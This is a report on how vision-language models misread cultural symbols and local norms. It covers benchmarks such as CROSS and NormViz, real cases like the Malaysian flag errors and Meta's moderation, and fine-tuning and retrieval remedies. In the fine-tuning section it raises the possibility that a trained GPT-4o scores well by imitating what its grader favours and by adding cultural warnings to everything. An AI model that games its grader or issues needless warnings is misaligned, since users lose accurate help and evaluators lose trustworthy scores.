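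According to the paper's full results, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 61.79% for awareness and 60.58% for compliance, the highest compliance of all 21 models. The abstract mistakenly gives its compliance as 37.73%, which is its score for education. Gemini's responses therefore recognized norms and respected them about equally often, but explained them much less often. The abstract's figure would mean that they often recognized a norm and then recommended breaking it.

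The models did worse on regional norms. On this smaller part of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's awareness in English fell to 40.3% and GPT-4o's to 6.7%. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on Saudi Arabia, Japan and Nigeria, and worst on Mexico, France and Indonesia. This pattern does not fit a simple Western bias, although France has only 36 of the 1,284 questions.

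Most models scored lower on awareness of norms when questions were in local languages, and GPT-4o's score fell by a third. Part of the drop may come from differences in the questions, since the English scores include the two extra versions that GPT-4o wrote. The practical harm is also uncertain, because someone who asks in Persian about a gift in Iran probably already knows the rules on alcohol. A French or Korean visitor needs the warning more, but CROSS does not include questions about Iran in French or Korean.

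### Compliance by accident

The two small Qwen models have surprisingly high compliance scores. Qiu and colleagues warn that these scores may be inflated, because the models failed to recognise what was in the picture and so never recommended it.

In one example, a user planning a trip to Indonesia wants to use the skirt in a picture as a beach towel. The skirt is a sarong, and the norm in the answer key is that sarongs are traditional garments, not towels. Qwen2.5-VL 7B replied that the picture showed only a pattern and no skirt, and suggested markets that sell towels with traditional designs. GPT-4o gave the reply a 1 for compliance, which a human rater changed to 0. The user got no warning against using a sarong as a towel and could still buy one at the market.

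Qwen2.5-VL 3B complied in 25.6% of its English answers but showed awareness of the norm in only 2.9%. So at least 22.7% of its answers, or almost nine in ten of the compliant ones, complied without any sign that the model had noticed the norm.

Qiu and colleagues apply the warning only to the small Qwen models, but the same calculation gives at least a fifth for GPT-4o. For example, a user wanted a temporary tattoo for a party in Thailand, copied from a picture of a Sak Yant, a sacred Thai design. GPT-4o declined to identify the tattoo and suggested online shops and local artists. The grader counted this answer as compliant, but the human rater did not. Awareness is therefore the better score for comparing models.

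CROSS also doesn't penalize any model for false alarms. Every question contains a hidden violation, so a model that objected to every gift would lose nothing. False alarms matter in the sarong case because many Indonesians use everyday sarongs as blankets or baby slings, so a stern warning about a towel might itself be an over-reaction. The team could have added harmless versions of the questions, such as one where the same wine glasses are for a colleague in France. Without them, it is unclear how much of the large improvement Qiu and colleagues got from fine-tuning GPT-4o is just extra caution.

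### Who bears the harm

CROSS measures bad advice that nobody acted on, so it doesn't measure actual harm. The next table groups the possible harms by who would bear them and gives the kind of evidence for each.

| Who is harmed | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers and their hosts | An assistant recommends an offensive gift or gesture | Test results |
| Publishers and advertisers | An image generator distorts a national symbol | Real cases in Malaysia |
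| People who share pictures of customs or sacred signs | A filter removes harmless pictures | A real case for traditional dress, none found for religious swastikas |
| People whom a local insult targets | A filter does not recognise the insult | Test results |
| People near a fire | A model takes an emergency for a festival | Test results |
| Communities whose objects are in museums | A model describes a type and not the object | Weak test results |

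No news report seems to describe a traveller who gave offence after an AI model misread a picture. The reported travel failures are of other kinds. *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026), a list compiled by the betting company Bodog, describes a local guide in Peru who stopped two hikers about to set off for a canyon that did not exist. It also describes a traveller to Chile whom ChatGPT had wrongly told that no visa was needed.

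The lack of reports is weak evidence that such offence is rare, because offence is much easier to overlook than a missing visa. A host who receives an unlucky gift may say nothing, and a guest who never learns of the mistake can't blame an assistant for it.

### The Malaysian flag without its crescent

In one of the clearest public incidents, the Malaysian Chinese-language newspaper *Sin Chew Daily* printed the national flag without its crescent on the front page in April 2025, during a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. The newspaper blamed an AI-generated image, according to Newswav's *Sin Chew disciplines staff, tightens editorial processes over AI-generated flag mistake* (2025). The crescent represents Islam as the religion of the federation. The Home Ministry called its omission serious negligence and investigated the newspaper under one law on national emblems and another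 on printing.

People filed 13 police reports over the picture, the king condemned the mistake, and the newspaper suspended two editors, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia’s AI Flag Fiascos*, a commentary by the media researcher Nuurrianti Jalli. The Vibes' *Home Ministry probes display of incomplete Jalur Gemilang at baby expo* reports that police also detained the editor-in-chief and the deputy chief editor for a few hours. Some critics called the omission treason. Jalli notes that a mistake like this is especially easy to politicise when a Chinese-language newspaper makes it, so the picture also exposed a minority's newspaper to charges of disloyalty.

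Within days, a second Chinese-language newspaper printed a flag without the crescent, and a Singaporean company released a promotional video with an incomplete flag. The education ministry had to recall a report in which the flag had two stars instead of one and eight stripes instead of 14, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Yet another Jalur Gemilang snafu, this time by education ministry* (2025). Jalli attributes all four mistakes to AI tools. The ministry blamed carelessness, which doesn't rule out an AI tool, since someone also had to approve the picture.

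These harms are documented, but they are not clear cases of a model misreading a symbol's meaning. The generators drew the flag incorrectly, and people were so angry because of what it means. Jalli suspects that training data contain too few examples of such emblems. An official quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *AI-generated Jalur Gemilang images need checks to avoid disrespect* points to missing official references and unclear prompts. Neither explanation comes from an experiment. A simple check would be to ask the same generators for the American flag and see whether they also leave out stars and stripes.

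### When a filter removes harmless pictures

Over-flagging also harms people. In July 2024, an Instagram user posted a picture of two Himba women from Namibia in their traditional dress, which leaves the breasts bare. The caption named the Himba. An automated classifier for nudity and pornography removed the post, and a human reviewer at Meta, Instagram's owner, confirmed the removal. The case went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

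The Oversight Board states its conclusion in the title of its decision, *Ban on Showing Indigenous Nudity Disproportionately Limits Expression*. The classifier probably classified the picture correctly, since the Himba women in it were bare-breasted and Meta's rules banned such pictures. The rule itself gave their dress the wrong meaning, so even a model with perfect knowledge of Himba customs would have had to remove the picture. The person whose post was removed seems to have been a tourist, but the rule also applies to Himba people who share pictures of themselves.

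For symbols that hate groups use, the default reading is part of Meta's written policy. Three Instagram posts led the Board to examine it in Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025). Meta sorts these symbols into three groups:

- A very short list of notorious symbols, which reviewers treat as violations in routine moderation.
- A much larger list of symbols that people mostly use in connection with a hateful group or ideology. Reviewers treat these as violations too, unless the post falls under an exception such as political discussion.
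- A very short list of symbols that also have common harmless uses. Specialists assess these in context.

The kolovrat, a type of swastika, is in the second group. Neo-Nazis use it, but so do some pagans "without apparent extremist intent", according to Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025). Meta's policy is to remove a post when the user's intent is unclear, so a pagan who posts a kolovrat without a caption would have the post removed, although the account would get no penalty.

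In the kolovrat case, the caption expressed Slavic pride and the picture included the words "Slavic Army". Most of the Board agreed with the removal, but a minority rejected any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism. Meta's specialists had decided to remove the post, so the case is not evidence of an AI error.

No public record seems to exist of a filter removing a Hindu or Buddhist swastika, but that is weak evidence that such removals are rare. The Board found that Meta does not collect detailed enough data on how it enforces these rules, and asked for a system that detects when a symbol leads to many wrongful removals. Hindus and Buddhists may also have had little say in the case. Of the 100 public comments, 95 came from the United States and Canada, and only two came from Central and South Asia.

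Complaints about Meta's automated moderation in general are easier to find. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI systems delete Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and often handle the appeals too. According to Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026), the Indian government asked Meta in August 2026 to have people review AI-led removals, because keyword-based takedowns can remove legitimate posts. Both reports describe what a user whose temple picture was wrongly removed would face, though neither is about cultural symbols.

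### When a filter misses a local insult

The opposite error leaves people exposed to insults that outsiders don't recognise. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 descriptions of everyday scenes that look harmless to most people but include a gesture, symbol or practice with a harmful meaning in one of six regions. A native speaker from the region confirmed that each was harmful there. Language models then rated the harm from 0 to 10. One had no cultural instructions, while the others each played an anthropologist from one region and received a summary of its history and norms.

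The regional raters gave scenes from their own region an average of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the rater without cultural instructions. On 2,648 prompts that are harmful anywhere, the averages differed by only 0.02, so the regional raters were not stricter in general.

Jang and colleagues also gave the East Asian rater a summary for the wrong region, Europe. The rater's average for East Asian scenes was 7.67 with its own region's summary, 7.45 with no summary and 7.16 with the European one. The correct summary therefore helped by only 0.22 points, and the wrong one did slightly more harm, lowering the average by 0.29 points.

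A score of 6.92 is still high, so many filters would probably stop such scenes if they gave them this score. But the raters had information about which kind of harm to look for, such as religious or political harm, which a real filter may lack. They also read descriptions instead of looking at pictures, so they didn't have to recognise a small symbol in a busy scene. Both differences suggest that real filters miss more than the 0.82-point gap implies.

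Like CROSS, the test has no harmless scenes with local symbols, so its results can't show whether a rater with regional knowledge would also give higher scores to a temple swastika or a friendly "OK" sign. Publishing such material is also risky, because people could use a list of coded insults to insult others. Yerukola and colleagues acknowledge this risk for NormViz, and Jang and colleagues keep the explanations of their scenes out of the public release.

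### Emergencies and museum labels

The most serious possible harm is physical. Some models in Yu and colleagues' study mistook emergencies for celebrations. A person standing near a wildfire would hardly need a model to recognise the danger, so the risk is greater where nobody is watching, for instance if an automatic system sorts camera images and labels a burning building as a festival. The study did not test such a system.

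Generic descriptions of museum objects cause harm more slowly. If a museum used them in its online catalogue, people searching for their own community's work would find labels too general to tell one piece from another, and later models could learn from those labels. Jiang and colleagues' seven examples make this plausible, but curators' texts lost about as much in the same test, so it is unclear whether replacing those texts with a model's descriptions would make catalogues worse.

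## Do more data, fine-tuning or looking things up fix it?

Newer models correctly answer far more questions about a country's history, food and daily life than GPT-4o did in 2024, but they have improved less at judging local norms. Fine-tuning can raise scores sharply, in one case with only about a thousand examples, though much of the gain seems to come from learning what kind of answer scores well on a test. Looking things up and asking which country the user means could help where training does not, but the fine-tuning studies tested neither.

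### Have newer models closed the gap?

For *CVQA*, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) worked with native speakers to collect about 10,000 questions on pictures from 30 countries. GPT-5 scored 74.7% when Irawan and colleagues gave it this test without telling it the country. They compare this with 48.7% for InstructBLIP, which they take to be the best earlier result.

That comparison overstates the progress. InstructBLIP is an open model, and the 2025 survey *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* reports that open models lagged well behind closed ones on CVQA. Qiu and colleagues report a score of 87.5% for GPT-4o, higher than GPT-5's. The two runs probably used different prompts, so the scores don't show which model is better.

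WorldCuisines, a test about dishes, gives a fairer comparison. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 identified the dish correctly 92.7% of the time and its country 78.4% of the time. The best earlier scores, from GPT-4o, were 88.4% and 66.5%.

The clearest evidence of progress comes from Poland. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks on Polish language and culture, including 300 questions about pictures. A program checks each answer for required words and gives no partial credit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the three picture categories, each with 100 questions.

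| Model | History and culture | Contemporary life | Geography and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 39 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 51 | 40 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 73 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 76 | 62 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 83 | 85 |

The newest OpenAI and Google models in the main comparison are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 answered 224 of the 300 questions correctly, a large improvement on GPT-4o's 128. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 250. The scores may understate what OpenAI's models can do, because these models refused more often than others to identify people or works of art, even historical ones.

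A second Polish test leaves more room for improvement. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,366 questions about 1,117 pictures. Almost 30% of the pictures came from the question writers' own collections, so models are unlikely to have seen those pictures in training. The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5 397B, scored 71.5%, and the models did worst on dialects and regional expressions.

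That weakness is consistent with the objection that a country is not one culture, since a model can know standard Polish and national landmarks but not what a word means in one region. The score also partly measures spelling. For example, a model that correctly names the Warsaw Uprising still gets the question wrong if it breaks Polish capitalisation rules.

Qwen3.5 scored far lower on PUMA, getting about half of the picture questions right. The tests differ in both questions and format. Nearly three quarters of the questions that Kołos and colleagues wrote are yes/no or multiple choice, so a model doesn't have to produce the answer. Scores on the two tests are therefore hard to compare.

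Both tests also mostly measure factual knowledge, and progress on norms has been slower. On NormViz-Bench, which uses near-identical pairs of pictures, GPT-5.2 scored only about six points higher than GPT-4o, which had barely beaten guessing. The improvement was larger on CROSS, which tests everyday advice, where Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized the local norm about three times as often as GPT-4o. Newer models are better, but a high score on a subject like Polish history is weak evidence that a model will recognize a local norm in a picture.

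### Three attempts at fine-tuning

Three teams tried to speed this up by training existing models on cultural examples. The table gives their main results in percent. The measures differ, so the before and after figures are comparable only within a row.

| Training material | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureVerse, 196,673 questions | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Recognition | 51.2 | 88.0 |
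| CultureVerse, 196,673 questions | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Knowledge | 48.1 | 90.9 |
| NormViz-Train, 64,288 generated pictures | Qwen3-VL 4B | Group accuracy | 14.9 | 27.7 |
| NormViz-Train, 64,288 generated pictures | Qwen3-VL 8B | Group accuracy | 19.6 | 26.7 |
| About 1,100 written examples of advice | GPT-4o | Awareness on CROSS | 20.3 | 80.4 |

The smallest training set, with about 1,100 examples, produced the largest gain. That is too few to cover the customs of 16 countries in any depth, so GPT-4o probably learned something other than a long list of norms.

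### Did CultureVLM learn cultures or questions?

Liu and colleagues trained Phi-3-Vision, Llama 3.2 Vision and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The four models' recognition scores ranged from 51% to 72% before training and from 87% to 90% afterwards, slightly above GPT-4o's 84.7%.

The training set includes every concept in the test, though in different photographs. The models may have learned something useful from it, but their scores don't measure how well they would do on concepts outside the training set.

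However, learning the concepts one by one cannot explain the whole gain. When the team trained on just 5% of the data, the scores were only slightly lower than with the full set. The full set has about ten questions per concept, so a random 5% would include at least one question for only about 40% of the concepts (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). The models must therefore have improved on many concepts they had not seen in training.

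Liu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on data from one continent at a time. The next table shows its accuracy afterwards, in percent, on things from Africa and Asia. Before this training, its accuracy across all continents was 51.2% for recognition and 48.1% for knowledge.

| Trained on | Recognition, Africa | Recognition, Asia | Knowledge, Africa | Knowledge, Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa only | 85.8 | 72.7 | 86.8 | 75.8 |
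| Asia only | 75.8 | 88.6 | 81.3 | 88.8 |
| Oceania only | 64.1 | 63.1 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

Suppose the original model recognised Asian things about as well as things in general, at 51%. Training on Asian examples then added about 37 points, and training on African examples alone added about 21 points on the same Asian questions. More than half of the gain therefore needed no Asian examples. That part probably didn't come from learning about Asian things, since learning about Ethiopian bread is unlikely to teach a model to recognise a Chinese opera.

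Liu and colleagues attribute this transfer to links between cultures. A simpler explanation is that the model learned patterns in how the questions were written. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test questions, so the correct options may have had a recognisable style.

The larger LLaVA model's results provide some support for this. Before training, it scored 38.5% on knowledge questions, almost ten points below the smaller model, probably because it had trouble answering in the expected form rather than because it had less knowledge. After training, it scored 92.2%, slightly more than the smaller model.

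If the models had merely learned to answer multiple-choice questions, they should also have improved on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test of school science. Their scores there hardly changed, which is some evidence against this explanation. What they learned seems specific to cultural questions or to the way GPT-4o writes them.

LLaVA-1.5 7B also improved by about 7% on average on CVQA, whose questions GPT-4o did not write. This is the best estimate of how much of the improvement carries over to other cultural questions, and it is far below the gain of about 40 points on the team's own test. Neither test is much evidence of how models handle symbols with several meanings, since CultureVerse's filter tends to exclude things found in many countries.

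### Why did Argentina get worse?

NormViz-Train addresses meaning more directly because its pictures show behaviour as well as objects. Yerukola and colleagues took norms from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements extracted from web pages, and used GPT-4o to remove any that matched a norm in the test. A check of 50 of these decisions found no missed matches.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 then drew each norm and a neutral counterpart, such as a red envelope and a yellow one. A separate model scored how well each picture matched both descriptions. The team added the two scores for pictures with their own descriptions, subtracted the two scores for pictures with each other's descriptions, and kept the pair if the result was above 0.8. For instance, if each envelope scored 0.9 for its own description and 0.3 for the other's, the result would be 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the team would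 keep the pair.

Each example included an explanation of what the picture shows and why the behaviour is or isn't appropriate. No people checked the training pictures.

After training, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 27.7%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 25.3%. Its score is well above guessing, so the model did learn to distinguish some of the pictures. It mainly became better at recognising that an ordinary scene has no special meaning. Its F1 score for neutral behaviour rose from 41.3 to 62.6, while its F1 score for significant behaviour barely moved, from 59.7 to 60.5.

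Its score for offensive behaviour rose from 12.1 to 29.8, which is still slightly less than a model would get by calling every picture offensive. A user who wants to avoid insults would not gain much from it.

The training set that worked best was also the one whose mix of labels was closest to the test's. About 39% of the test pictures show behaviour labelled significant, 43% neutral and 18% offensive. In the best training set, the shares were 35%, 50% and 15%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning how often each label is correct. The model also improved less on real photographs (8 points) than on generated pictures (15 points).

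Group accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and by 8 to 11 points in Europe, but fell by 11.5 points in Argentina. The reason is unclear. Argentina had been one of the easier countries for most models, so accuracy there had further to fall, and web statements about Argentine customs may also be less accurate than those about other countries. A developer who checked only the average would have released a model that worked worse for Argentine users.

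More examples of the same kind would probably not help much. Doubling the training set from about 32,000 pictures to 64,000 usually added between 0.1 and 2.6 points. Training on the same norms used in the test also helped only slightly, so a longer list of norms probably would not fix the problem.

### What did about 1,100 examples teach GPT-4o?

For CROSS, Qiu and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on CVQA's multiple-choice questions. Training on about 1,600 questions from the 16 countries in their test improved most scores, but training on about 2,400 from other countries had little or no effect. Learning facts about some countries therefore did little to make the model more careful about others.

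GPT-4o turned CVQA questions into text-only examples of advice. It extracted a norm from each question, invented a situation in which someone might break it, and wrote an answer that recognised the norm, explained it and suggested something suitable. One set had 1,094 examples from the tested countries and another had 1,152 from elsewhere. Both sets raised scores by 37 to 60 points.

The gain may have come from training on the norms in the test. Qiu and colleagues left out CVQA questions that directly assess those norms when they built the multiple-choice sets. The examples of advice came from the same source, but GPT-4o derived new norms from it and could have reintroduced a tested one. Such overlap can't explain most of the gain, though, because examples from other countries also helped.

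GPT-4o more likely learned to check for a local norm and mention it. It had probably picked up many of these norms already but seldom brought them up when a user asked where to buy something. Two other results fit this explanation:

- Pangea-7B, a model trained on data from 39 languages and cultures, does well on CVQA but showed awareness of the norm in only 7.7% of its English answers in the larger part of CROSS. Knowing facts about a culture did not make it give suitable advice.
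- The same training barely helped the small InternVL2.5 models. The 8-billion-parameter version gave compliant advice in 8.5% of cases before and 11.2% after. Qiu and colleagues blame its weak cultural knowledge, since it scored 59.6% on CVQA. If so, this kind of training mostly brings out what a model has already learned.

GPT-4o may have learned to add a cultural warning to everything, because every training example and every question in CROSS involves a possible offence. GPT-4o also wrote the example answers and graded the test, so a trained model could score higher by imitating the kind of answer GPT-4o rates highly. The improvement in noticing norms is probably real, but a score of 80% doesn't show that the model leaves out warnings when none is needed.

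The training also lowered GPT-4o's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures. The score fell from 68.9% to 63.3% after training on the tested countries and to 66.7% after training on the others. Preference tuning, which trains the model to favour a good answer over a bad one to the same question, reduced the MMMU score by only 1.1 points, but awareness reached 46% instead of 80%.

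### Which remedy suits which failure?

The three experiments address different parts of the problem. The table matches each kind of failure with the remedy that seems most suitable.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise the thing | A rare wind instrument | More varied training pictures, or a search by image | Better recognition after training; the search is untested in these experiments |
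| It misses the detail that matters | Four koi instead of three | Training on pictures with and without the detail | Modest gains from NormViz-Train |
| It has not learned the local meaning | The "OK" sign in Turkey | A newer model, or a search in a written reference | Large gains on Polish facts, smaller ones on norms |
| It has learned the norm but does not mention it | Wine glasses for a host in Iran | Training on examples of good advice | Large gains on CROSS, with no check for false alarms |
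| It cannot tell which country is meant | The "OK" sign with no other clue | Asking the user, or stating the exceptions | Not part of these experiments |

Prompts can also help with seeing, but less reliably, as Irawan and colleagues found when they told models to ignore misleading cues.

### Looking things up

Retrieval means that a system consults a reference before it answers. For a photograph it works roughly like this:

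1. The system turns the picture into a query. This can be a description in words or the list of numbers that an image encoder produces.
2. It searches a collection, such as encyclopaedia articles or captioned photographs, for the entries that match best.
3. It adds these entries to the user's question, and the model answers with both in view.

Looking symbols up has an advantage over fine-tuning because people can correct the reference without retraining the model. For example, when white supremacists took up the "OK" sign after 2017, an editor could have updated one article. The reference can also describe disagreement within a country about what a symbol means, which a single training label cannot.

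The weak point in looking things up is recognising the object. Models often have the facts about a rare object such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, but do not recognise it in a picture, so they cannot search for it by name. Searching by image is more promising in these cases because it can find a captioned photograph of the same instrument.

An image search for the koi plate would find other plates with koi and perhaps an article on koi as a symbol of good fortune, which would make the wrong answer more likely. To find the entry on the number four, the system would have to count the fish and include the number in its query, so it would have to do the hardest part of the visual task before the search could help.

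Yerukola and colleagues call retrieval promising but did not test it on NormViz-Bench. Retrieving the wrong entry could also be worse than retrieving nothing, for instance if the search returned the American meaning of a gesture for a question about Turkey.

Looking things up can also introduce errors from the sources. Etiquette guides contain many warnings and few notes that a gesture is harmless, so a system that consults them could flag even more harmless gestures.

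### Asking which country is meant

None of the fine-tuning experiments covers cases where the country isn't given. NormViz names the country in every question, CROSS mentions it in the user's request, and most things in CultureVerse are specific to a single country. A model could do well on all three and still give the American meaning of the "OK" sign to someone who is about to use it in Turkey but hasn't said so.

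The simplest remedy is for the model to ask the user which country matters, though it must still have learned, or look up, what the sign means there. Asking "Where are you from?" would mislead the model if a Canadian wants to use the photograph in a Turkish advertisement. "Where will people see this?" is better for an advertisement, but for an old family photograph the model needs to know where it was taken. The phone's language and location are poor substitutes for asking, since people often plan trips abroad while at home.

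Asking users every time which country they mean would be tiresome. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 users who send a photograph of the "OK" sign mean a country where it is friendly. A model that always asks would delay those 95 unnecessarily to protect the other five. It could instead answer immediately that the sign usually means "all right" but is an insult in some countries, including Brazil and Turkey. This would protect most of the five, and the other 95 would only have to read one extra sentence.

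Asking the user a clarifying question is worth the delay when a symbol's meaning differs between countries and a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as before someone prints a poster. A user who only wants the name of a flower in a photograph of a pond doesn't need to be asked.

To do any of this, a model has to recognise that the country matters. A model that has learned only the friendly meaning of the "OK" sign has nothing to prompt it to ask about the country. Developers could train models on examples where the right response is a question, much as Qiu and colleagues trained GPT-4o to mention norms. The training would also need examples where the model should simply answer, or it might start asking about every picture.
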